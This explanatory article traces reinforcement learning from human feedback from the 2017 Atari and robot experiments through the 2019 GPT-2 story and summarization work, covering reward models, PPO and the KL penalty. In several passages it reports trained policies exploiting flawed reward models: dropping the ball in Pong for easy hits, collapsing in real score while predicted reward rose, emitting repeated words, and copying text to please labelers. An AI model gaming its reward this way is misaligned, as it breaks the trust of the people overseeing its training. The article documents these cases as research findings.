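# Reinforcement learning from human feedback, from Atari games in 2017 to ChatGPT in 2022

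## How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare outputs and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict those picks, and the first model then learns to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in June 2017 that the method could teach programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. OpenAI applied it to language models in 2019 and said it used the method to train ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022. Developers still use RLHF in 2026, though *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one of several stages in training a current model.

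The method exists because some goals are hard to write as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A programmer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough definition would often produce behavior that scores well but isn't what the programmer wanted. A person watching two attempts can usually tell which went better. The name came later than the method. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to papers from 2021 and 2022, while the 2017 paper used the term preference-based reinforcement learning.

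### Policies, rewards and language models

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation, and training changes the policy so that it earns more reward. In Lambert's example of a thermostat, the situation is the room temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. At first the policy turns the heater on and off at random. After many trials, it settles on turning the heater on when the room is cold.

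A programmer can write a thermostat's reward in one line of code, but nobody can do the same for a good summary or a helpful answer, so language models need another source of reward.

A language model starts out as a base model, a network that has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text. It writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, since lists of questions are common on the web.

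Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fixes much of this. Labelers, the people a developer pays to write example answers or compare outputs, write good responses to a set of prompts, and the model continues its next-token training on those responses. But *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that this kind of training doesn't distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms. The training also pushes the model to imitate every example, including the bad ones.

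Reinforcement learning can begin at this point because a language model is already a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the answer as the action. The model receives one reward for the whole answer. The main difference from the thermostat is that the thermostat's policy begins at random, while a language model begins with everything it picked up from its training text.

### The loop

After supervised fine-tuning, which some projects skip, the procedure has four steps:

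1. The current model writes several outputs for each of many prompts.
2. Labelers compare the outputs for a prompt and choose the best. One such judgment is a comparison.
3. A second network, the reward model, trains on the comparisons until it can give any output a score that predicts human preference.
4. The policy trains by reinforcement learning to earn high scores from the reward model.

Developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved policy's outputs and repeat the process, either continuously while the policy trains or in large separate batches. The reward model makes the method practical. Reinforcement learning may need scores for millions of outputs, far more than people could read, and the reward model supplies them after training on some thousands of human judgments.

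In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used comparisons instead of numerical scores because people in early experiments struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. In tests on artificial tasks, comparisons were almost as useful to the reward model as scores.

### From comparisons to a score

A language reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. To train it on comparisons, researchers need a rule that connects two scores to a choice between them. They use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

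P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two outputs and e is about 2.718. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is e² / (e² + e¹), or 7.39 / 10.11, which is 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%, because only the gap matters. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

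Only the differences between scores matter, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labelers' own example answers averaged 0.

Training then minimizes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are:

loss = −log P(chosen output preferred to rejected output)

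If the gap is 1 and the labeler picks the higher-scoring output, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, using natural logarithms. If the labeler picks the other output, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Each training step raises the score of the labeler's choice relative to the other output. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap is larger when the prediction was worse, with a magnitude of 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.

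People often disagree about which of two outputs of similar quality is better, which lowers the agreement rate (how often two people choose the same output). The loss works quite well despite this disagreement. If 73 labelers out of 100 prefer A to B, the average loss is lowest when A's reward is about 1 higher than B's, so the reward model learns the size of a preference from how often people express it, though no labeler states a size. The formula works less well for plain mistakes, because it predicts near-certainty when the gap in reward is large, but people sometimes press the wrong button even then. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of choices were random, which caps every predicted probability at 95%.

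### Training the policy

Once the reward model can score any output, the rest is fairly ordinary reinforcement learning. The policy writes a batch of answers and the reward model scores them. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make the tokens in answers that scored better than expected more likely, and the tokens in answers that scored worse than expected less likely. Another network, the value function, predicts the expected score in advance.

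Training is slow if each adjustment to the policy is too small, and OpenAI warned that performance can collapse if it is too large. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in most of the language projects, limits how much the policy can gain from any one batch. PPO, as described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), compares the probability of each action under the new policy with its probability under the policy that produced the batch. Once the ratio of the two has moved by a set amount, typically 20%, in the direction that raises reward, moving it further adds nothing to the training objective. For example, if a token in a good answer had a probability of 0.10, raising it above 0.12 brings no further benefit until the next batch.

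On seven simulated robot tasks, training averaged 0.82 with the 20% limit and −0.39 without a limit, on a scale where a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. PPO came out in July 2017, a month after the Atari work, which used two older algorithms.

### The KL penalty

PPO limits the size of each update but not how far the policy can move over thousands of updates. The reward model was trained on only certain kinds of output, and its scores are unreliable for output that is very different. Training the policy to raise its score can therefore reach a point where higher scores go with output that people judge to be worse, which is called over-optimization. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* explains that, at the extreme, the policy can write gibberish that earns a high reward.

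The usual protection is a deduction from the reward. Ziegler and colleagues, following earlier work by Jaques and colleagues, trained their policy on

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

where r is the reward model's score for an answer, π is the probability the policy now gives that answer, ρ is the probability the starting model gave it, and β sets the price of drifting. If the policy has doubled an answer's probability, log(π/ρ) is 0.69, and with β = 0.5 the answer loses about 0.35 from its score. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the log term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a measure that is zero when they are identical and grows as they part. Hence the name KL penalty.

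The starting model differs between projects, but Stiennon and colleagues measured drift from the supervised fine-tuned model, as did Ouyang and colleagues for InstructGPT. Drift can also reduce a model's skill at tasks unrelated to the comparisons, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax.

The penalty would be needed even with a perfect reward model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy for a plain reward puts all of its probability on the single highest-scoring output. Asked for a story, such a model would tell the same one every time. With the penalty, the best policy is instead

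π ∝ ρ · e^(r/β)

which means: take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it by e^(r/β), and rescale so that the results add up to 1. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the derivation. In outline, the average penalized reward equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and this target, so it is highest when the two coincide.

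Take a prompt with two possible answers. The starting model gives the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. The reward model scores them 0 and 1, and β is 0.5. The first answer's weight is 0.8 × e⁰ = 0.8. The second's is 0.2 × e² = 1.48. Dividing by the total of 2.28 gives the second answer a probability of 65%, up from 20%. Some alternatives show why training should stop there:

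| Probability of the second answer | Average reward | Average penalty | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no change) | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 65% (the optimum) | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| 100% (always the better answer) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Always giving the better answer earns no more net reward than leaving the policy unchanged. A higher β keeps the policy closer to where it started. At β = 1, the probability of the better answer reaches only 40%. At β = 0.1, a value Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, it would reach 99.98%.

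Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. This interpretation makes clear how much the result depends on the starting model. With β = 0.5 and a reward gap of 1, the probability of an answer that the starting model would give once in a million tries rises to about seven in a million. In theory, a smaller β would raise it much further, but the policy learns only from answers it generates, and it may never generate that one.

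Real training runs do not quite reach the optimum the formula describes. In a test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues found that a policy trained on two million sampled texts still earned significantly less than the optimal reward, though longer training largely closed the gap. It is also unclear how much the explicit penalty adds over stopping training early. Gao and colleagues (2022), as cited in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), found that at the same distance from the starting model, policies trained with the penalty scored higher on the reward model but earned no more true reward.

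### The chain from 2017 to 2022

All of these pieces were in print by September 2019. ChatGPT appeared 38 months later.

| Date | Months since previous | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | – | OpenAI and DeepMind train policies for Atari games and simulated robots on human comparisons |
| November 2018 | 17 | Researchers from the same two companies add human demonstrations to comparisons on Atari games |
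| September 2019 | 10 | OpenAI applies the method to GPT-2, a language model, for story continuations and summaries |
| September 2020 | 12 | OpenAI trains larger models to summarize Reddit posts |
| September 2021 | 12 | OpenAI extends the work to summaries of whole books |
| December 2021 | 3 | OpenAI presents WebGPT, which answers questions with the help of a web browser |
| January 2022 | 1 | OpenAI makes InstructGPT the default in its paid service for software developers |
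| March 2022 | 2 | OpenAI publishes the InstructGPT paper |
| November 2022 | 8 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT to the public |

The last step, from InstructGPT to ChatGPT, added little to the method. OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT, which Lambert quotes, described the same methods as InstructGPT with slight differences in data collection. The pretrained models also grew over these years, from 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) in the 2019 work to 175 billion in the largest InstructGPT model. There may have been new ideas that the equations above do not show. OpenAI also had to learn how to recruit labelers and get reliable judgments from them, and to decide to build a general assistant and release it to the public.

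## Atari games and simulated robots, 2017 and 2018

Researchers had trained programs on human judgments for at least eight years before OpenAI and DeepMind did so with Atari games. The earlier systems had most of the parts of RLHF, including a learned model of what the person wants and comparisons between two attempts. But they handled only small problems, such as balancing a pole or driving a simulated car up a hill.

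### Human judgments before 2017

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced a system called TAMER. A person watches a program act and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The program learns to predict the key presses, then takes the action with the highest predicted approval. It doesn't look ahead, because Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer has already considered the long-term effects of each action.

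Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris. After two practice runs, they got it to clear an average of about 66 lines by the third game of a new run. The automated methods in the main comparison cleared five lines or fewer at that stage, though the best of them reached more than 580,000 lines per game after 3,000 games. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the program further.

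The idea of comparing whole attempts came from work on robot swarms. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, wanted to train robots when the goal applied to the whole swarm and nobody could say what each robot should do. In their method, the robot shows a behavior and an expert ranks it against earlier ones. The program then fits a scoring formula to the rankings and uses the formula to search for a better behavior to show next. In a simulated maze, the robot needed an average of 39 demonstrations to reach its target with the learned formula, compared with 140 when the search relied on the expert's rankings alone.

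*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) then had the program choose demonstrations by how useful the expert's answer was likely to be. On a car-driving task and a simplified model of cancer treatment, the program needed about 15 comparisons to match a method that started from an expert's own demonstration. The "expert" in these experiments was a program that ranked attempts by a fixed rule, so they are weak evidence of how well real people would do.

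Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, asked an expert to compare short snippets instead, mostly 10 or 20 steps long. On the car task, it took more than 500 random questions to match 50 well-chosen ones. But the expert was again simulated, and the method needed a simulator that could start both snippets from the same chosen state.

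In *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (2012), Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues worked out the theory of learning from rankings without numerical rewards. They cited a medical study that assigned a reward of −60 to a patient's death, a number with no clear justification. They also pointed to chess databases, in which human annotators mark moves as good, dubious or blunders without scoring how good or bad they are. Their algorithm learns to rank the actions available in each situation, but it got its rankings by simulating what happened after each action, not from people.

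These systems stayed small partly because they depended on a short list of features, which are numbers that describe the situation or the behavior. TAMER and both of Akrour's systems scored behavior with a weighted sum of features, and Wilson's policies used a hand-built list. In *APRIL*, an algorithm grouped similar sensor readings into clusters and described each attempt by the share of time it spent in each cluster, so Christiano and colleagues aren't quite right to describe the features in this line of work as hand-coded. The number of clusters can grow exponentially as they get finer, so *APRIL*'s method would have been hard to extend to something as detailed as a video game screen.

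The other obstacle was that the expert judged whole attempts. In the maze, the expert gave one ranking for 2,000 steps of movement, and the ranking didn't show which steps were good. Akrour and colleagues suggested learning from fragments of attempts as future work, since an expert might like or dislike an attempt because of only part of it.

### How the 2017 system worked

Christiano and colleagues replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network. For Atari, its input was the last four screen frames. They also asked people to compare clips of 1 to 2 seconds, which did not have to start from the same state. Policy training, labeling and reward-model training ran at the same time. For Atari, they trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 comparisons so that new labels would have enough influence.

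For each pair, the person could choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The system discarded "can't tell" answers and counted a tie as half a vote for each clip.

The reward model assigned a reward to each time step, and a clip's score was the sum of its steps' rewards. The Bradley-Terry formula turned the two clips' scores into a predicted choice. A single comparison didn't show which of the 25 steps in an Atari clip made it better, but over thousands of comparisons, the kinds of steps that kept appearing in preferred clips got higher rewards. The policy therefore got feedback at every step, even though people judged only whole clips.

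The system trained three reward models, each on a different random resample of the comparisons, and averaged their normalized outputs. It also used the models to choose which pairs of clips to show people. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each model predict the person's choice, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If the models predict a 90%, 50% and 10% chance that a person prefers the left clip, the person's answer will correct at least one of them. If all three predict 70%, the system is less likely to ask about that pair. Christiano and colleagues called this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

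The 2017 system also allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a person would answer at random, even on easy pairs. Wilson and colleagues had earlier assumed that an expert errs mostly when two snippets are hard to tell apart, and *Interactive Robot Education*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, had dealt with wrong answers given by mistake or from lack of interest.

Before the policy had learned anything, people compared 500 pairs of clips of random Atari play. The rate of new comparisons then fell during training, to half its starting level after 5 million frames. To remove other clues about the goal, the researchers blacked out the score on the Atari screen and hid the signal that a game had ended. A policy could learn a lot from that signal alone, since it marked the player's death.

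The labelers were contractors who didn't know the algorithm. They got a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and for Atari they also had to play the game for five minutes. Their instructions were to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to ignore how the player had got into the situation. They took 3 to 5 seconds on average to answer.

Christiano and colleagues tested several of these choices by removing them. Single frames worked much worse than clips on the robot tasks. Longer clips were more useful to the reward model per clip but less useful per frame, and very short ones wasted time because people needed a moment to understand them. The researchers chose the shortest length at which the time people spent on a clip grew roughly in proportion to its length. Training also went poorly when labels were gathered only at the start.

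Another test trained reward models on either comparisons between clips or each clip's true total reward. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied a lot, which made exact totals hard to predict. On Atari, where the system had already reduced rewards to little more than whether they were positive or negative, neither kind of label was consistently better.

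### Results on robots and games

All the standard tasks had a known reward, which the researchers hid from the policy and used to measure its performance. They also used this reward to create synthetic labels, replacing the person with a program that always picked the clip with more reward.

The eight robot tasks ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They included making a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant" move to the right, and keeping a pendulum upright. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. On the ant task, human labels did better than synthetic ones, apparently because the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the policies did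 slightly better than policies trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest this happened because the learned reward gave credit to behavior that usually leads to reward later, which makes learning easier.

Atari was harder. The researchers collected 5,500 human comparisons for each of seven games. If no clip appeared twice, these covered 275,000 of the 50 million steps in a training run, or about 0.55%. Training on human labels mostly worked as well as training on the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as training on 40% fewer synthetic labels. Training on synthetic labels came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, and did so more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert. On Breakout and Space Invaders it never matched ordinary reinforcement learning, though the policies improved a lot.

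In Qbert, the player hops between blocks to change their color. The policy trained on human labels never got past the first level. With synthetic labels, its performance eventually came close to that of ordinary reinforcement learning, so the algorithm could learn the game. The human judgments are therefore the more likely cause of the failure, and Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Qbert are confusing to watch.

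In the racing game Enduro, by contrast, the policy trained on human feedback beat the one trained on the game's real score. The game rewards a player for passing cars, which a policy that acts at random rarely manages, so ordinary reinforcement learning with the same algorithm struggled, as did training on synthetic labels. People rewarded any progress toward passing a car, which gave the policy something to learn from early on. A different algorithm, DQN, could get similar results from the real score, so part of the gain came from the weakness of the baseline.

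Every result with human labels comes from a single run, while the other curves are averages of three or five runs. Reinforcement learning results often vary between runs, so small differences on one game don't mean much. The labeling was also uneven. One of the researchers labeled two of the robot tasks because time was short, and progress on the hopper was irregular because a contractor departed from the usual labeling schedule.

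The best-known result, in which the hopper learned to do repeated backflips, had no score to compare with. The hopper landed upright each time, after learning from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, a policy learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background confused it. It isn't clear how to write a reward for these behaviors by hand. The researchers gave this feedback themselves, and the evidence of success is a set of videos.

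### What the labels cost

Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost of an Atari training run. A rented machine with 16 processors and one graphics card cost about $700 a month, and the run took about a day, so the computing cost about $25. Collecting 5,000 labels took about five hours, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

They concluded that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns. By their figures, halving the number would save $18 of the $61 total. They had collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's experiments with less than ten times as much human time, because each judgment was quicker.

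This conclusion holds for judgments that take less than four seconds and need no expertise. The estimate includes only hours at the minimum wage and leaves out the cost of recruiting people, writing instructions and repeating failed runs. For tasks where people need minutes to decide, labor would make up more of the total cost, and reducing the number of labels would matter more.

### Adding demonstrations

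In November 2018, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues published a follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, which was motivated by two weaknesses of comparisons. Comparisons carry little information, only a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time, and they give little help with exploration. In a game such as Montezuma's Revenge, which gives points rarely, a policy that acts at random hardly ever does anything worth rewarding. Neither clip in a pair then tends to show useful behavior, so the person can't teach the policy much by choosing between them.

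To show the policy how to play, a professional game tester recorded between three and nine episodes of each of nine games. The policy first learned to imitate the tester, then trained on a reward model as before, with up to 6,800 comparisons of its own clips. In some runs, the system also paired clips of the early policy with clips of the tester and automatically labeled the tester's clip as better. Many of the later language projects also began with imitation and then trained on a reward model.

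Demonstrations made a large difference on four games. On Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the policy made no progress from comparisons alone. On Qbert, about 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations beat 6,800 without them. Demonstrations also helped on Hero, another game that is hard to explore. They typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. They made little difference on most other games and hurt performance on Enduro, where the tester played worse than the trained policies.

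Adding comparisons also improved on imitation alone. According to the paper's abstract, it did so in seven of the nine games, but in the detailed results Private Eye is the only exception. The table compares the best version with synthetic labels to the tester and to the same algorithm trained on the game's real score.

| Game | Tester's average | Demonstrations and comparisons | Demonstrations and real score |
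|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues call the results on Pong and Enduro superhuman, but their human tester lost at Pong on average. The policy scored below the tester on six of the nine games, often by a lot. It fell short on Seaquest partly because it never learned to bring the submarine to the surface for air. Comparisons also didn't capture how many more points the game awards for rescuing divers than for shooting enemies, because a person who prefers 100 points to 10 gives the same answer as one who prefers 11 to 10.

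Results also depended heavily on the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm. The 2018 system used a version of DQN. Without demonstrations, it scored about 1,600 on Enduro, where the 2017 system had scored 0 with synthetic labels. On Beamrider, it scored about 3,000, compared with 10,000 for the 2017 system. Ibarz and colleagues also dropped the three-model ensemble, because choosing questions by how much the models disagreed worked no better than choosing at random and slowed training.

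### Exploiting the reward model

Most of the 2018 experiments used synthetic labels. When contractors did the labeling instead, the policy did better only on Beamrider, and did clearly worse on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. People made mistakes in 5% to 10% of their answers, which hurt performance a lot on Montezuma's Revenge but had only a minor effect on most games.

Some of the problems came from preferences that labelers expressed deliberately. In Pong and Breakout, they preferred clips in which the player hit the ball, whether or not it scored. The policy sometimes dropped the ball because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labeler penalized deaths, which the game's score doesn't, and the policy became passive. To encourage exploration, the labeler also favored clips in which the policy seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, but this trapped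 the policy in repetitive, unproductive behavior.

Ibarz and colleagues then tested what happens when people stop giving feedback. They froze the reward model from a successful run and trained a new policy on it from scratch. Although the new policies had a finished reward model from the start, they did no better on any game, and they did much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In this clear early case of over-optimization, the policy found behavior that the reward model wrongly scored highly, so the predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed.

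In the normal setup, where new labels kept arriving, such failures were temporary. Once a policy started to exploit an error, people saw clips of the exploit and marked them as bad, and the reward model changed. This worked even though contractors labeled new clips only about every six hours, after about a dozen rounds of training. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of label timing from every other difference between the two setups, but the contrast between predicted and real scores makes it hard to doubt that policies exploited errors in the reward model.

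### From games to useful tasks

By the end of 2018, researchers had mostly used the method to teach programs goals that a programmer had already written down as a score. This was useful for research because they could hide the score from the program, then use it to check whether the program had learned the right thing. But a game with a built-in score doesn't need human feedback, and a simulated robot that does backflips had no practical use. The experiments left open whether people could teach a task they wanted done when there was no score to check the result.

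The judgments were also unusually easy. People were told to consider only what they could see in a clip of less than two seconds, and five minutes of play was enough preparation. Even so, Qbert confused people, and the labels for Pong rewarded the wrong thing. Judging a summary requires reading the original text, and judging an answer may require knowing the subject. Neither project tested whether contractors would agree on such tasks with each other or with the researchers.

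The policies and reward models had learned almost nothing before training started. The 2017 policies began with random actions, and the 2018 policies began with a few recorded games. Ibarz and colleagues tried giving the reward model parts of a network already trained to recognize small photographs, but this reduced the number of labels needed only slightly, and only on a few games. Random play was good enough to start from in Pong, because the paddle sometimes hits the ball by chance and a person can see that this is better than missing it. A labeler would have no basis for choosing between two strings of random words, so applying the method to language required a model that could already write.

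## GPT-2 and the first language experiments at OpenAI, 2019

In September 2019, OpenAI published its first experiments with RLHF on a language model. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained to predict text from web pages. The researchers taught it to continue passages of fiction in a given style and to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. The style tasks needed few labels and went well. On summarization, labelers preferred the trained model's summaries to ones written by people, but the model had mostly learned to copy sentences from the source text.

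### Why the researchers moved to language

Three of the eight authors, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, had been designing safety methods in which people and models talk a problem through. In one method, debate, two models argue about an answer and a person judges. In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), Irving told the podcast host Daniel Filan that they had used only thought experiments and toy mathematical models, and needed real language to find out what worked.

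Ziegler and colleagues also had practical reasons. Other researchers had trained language models to score well on formulas such as ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one, but a higher ROUGE score could come with worse writing. OpenAI's blog post accompanying the paper, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), added that learning a reward from people lets developers train on criteria such as "don't lie".

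Amodei told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that model quality had held back attempts at debate, because two models must argue coherently enough for a person to judge them. Summarization was a smaller task, and Irving described it to Filan as "closed", meaning that a labeler needs only the article to judge the summary. Irving later decided this was wrong, since the best summaries use knowledge from outside the article to explain jargon or convert currencies.

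### The set-up

The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In each task, the model continued a piece of text. For summaries, the researchers added "TL;DR:" (too long; didn't read) after the article or post, because people online often write this before a short summary.

Labelers saw four outputs and picked the best. Reading a long post takes time, and four options get more information out of each reading than two. The formula for two outputs extends easily:

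P(A is the best of four) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B) + e^r(C) + e^r(D))

If all four outputs have the same score, each has a 25% chance. If A scores 1 higher than the other three, its chance is 2.72 / 5.72, or 48%.

The reward model and the policy both started as copies of the base model. Ziegler and colleagues tried several times to use one network for both, to save computation, but couldn't get it to work because they had at most 60,000 human labels, while the policy trained on 2 million outputs. To perform well at both tasks, a shared network would have needed many passes over the same labels, and the reward model would have overfitted to them. With separate networks, the reward model trained on the labels in a single pass.

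PPO then trained the policy for 2 million episodes, each with one prompt and one output. The reward model therefore scored about 33 outputs for every human judgment on the summarization tasks, and 400 on the style tasks with 5,000 judgments.

### Continuing stories

For the style tasks, the researchers first trained GPT-2 further on a collection of books. The model then continued short passages by 24 tokens, and labelers chose the most "positive and happy" continuation for one task and the most "vividly descriptive" for the other. In one passage, three people walk up to the counter of a police station, where a constable is studying some papers. In the base model's continuation, someone asks "can I help you?" After training for positive sentiment, the model wrote that the constable stood up and smiled, "obviously pleased to see them".

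Labelers preferred models trained on 5,000 comparisons to the base model in 88% of passages for sentiment and 86% for description, by a majority of three votes on each of 1,024 passages. Models trained on 20,000 comparisons were only slightly better, winning 52% and 53% of the time against those trained on 5,000. Ziegler and colleagues point to earlier evidence that language models can learn to classify sentiment from very few labeled examples. If so, the reward model could already recognize the relevant features of the text, and the comparisons mainly had to show it which ones people wanted.

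The researchers also trained a policy on an automatic reward, a classifier that predicted whether an Amazon review was positive. Labelers preferred the policy trained on human comparisons 77% of the time. The published samples suggest this was because the classifier-trained policy sometimes used the language of reviews in the middle of a novel, as when a character in a tense scene says, "I love this whole room."

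The experiment with the classifier also showed why the KL penalty mattered. Labelers judged only style, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without the penalty, the policy trained on the classifier answered every published prompt with the same string of repeated words, including "easily easily easily". The classifier rated this output 99.97% likely to be positive.

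These results have two weaknesses. Scale AI supplied both the labelers whose choices trained the models and those who judged the final models, so a high score shows that the policy learned what these labelers chose, which may differ from what the researchers wanted. The researchers also gave no error bars because they had no estimate of how much results varied between training runs. One descriptive model trained on 2,500 comparisons did badly, which they attributed to chance.

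In one run on the sentiment task, a code change reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to produce what people liked least. This would normally have led to gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the two reversals together kept the text natural. The instructions told labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. Their system gave labelers no way to halt a bad run, and they suggested adding one modeled on Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line.

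### Summaries that labelers preferred

Summarization was harder, and the main models used 60,000 labels. Most of these labels were for outputs the current policy produced during training. The policy started from the base model and never saw an example summary. For comparison, the researchers trained one model on the human-written summaries in each dataset and another on those summaries first and then with human feedback. They also tested simply copying the first three sentences of the text.

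| Opponent of the model trained on 60,000 labels | Model's wins, Reddit posts | Model's wins, news |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised model | 97% | 80% |
| Supervised training, then human feedback | 80% | 74% |
| Human-written reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

A small language model beat human writers 96% of the time, which is implausibly often, and Ziegler and colleagues called the result worrisome. The ROUGE scores also conflicted with it. On both datasets, the supervised model scored higher than the model trained only on human feedback.

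The explanation was that the feedback model mostly copied. It took 71% of its sentences whole from the source on Reddit and 98% on news. Its copying was selective. In one Reddit post, a fan of the musician Emma Blackery first explains why they are posting, then describes what the music means to them. The model skipped the explanation and copied the next four sentences almost word for word. Across the Reddit posts, its summaries began with the post's first three words 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a word such as "hi" or "okay". The base model also skipped such openings, so the policy may have learned little from the reward model beyond copying.

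To check accuracy, the researchers read summaries of 30 texts from each dataset and counted how many summaries made only statements the source supported. The table shows these counts beside the rate of copying, which is derived from OpenAI's published figures on how many sentences were new.

| Summaries from | Sentences copied, Reddit | Sentences copied, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
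|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised model | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised training, then human feedback | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Human feedback only | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

Thirty texts are too few to tell 8 from 11, but the gap between 8 and 26 is much too large to be due to chance. The models that wrote their own sentences often swapped people's names or merged separate statements into something false.

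### Why the model copied

One explanation is that copying was the easiest way for this model to be accurate. Labelers had instructions to penalize any information that wasn't in the text, but none about copying. The base model's summaries were mostly false, but when it copied a sentence, the sentence was usually true. A careful labeler would therefore often have picked the copy, and training would have made copies more common. On this account, the labelers weren't at fault, because GPT-2 rarely produced an accurate paraphrase for them to choose.

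But this doesn't explain why labelers voted against the human-written summaries. OpenAI reported that its researchers found these summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message, but labelers preferred the first three sentences of the text 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on news. OpenAI attributed this to labelers wanting to work fast, since checking whether a summary copies the text is quicker than checking whether it is true. Its post includes no direct evidence of this habit, such as labeling times or labelers' own reasons. There was other evidence of poor labels, though, since a researcher and a labeler chose the same Reddit summary out of four only 38% of the time, compared with 61% for two researchers.

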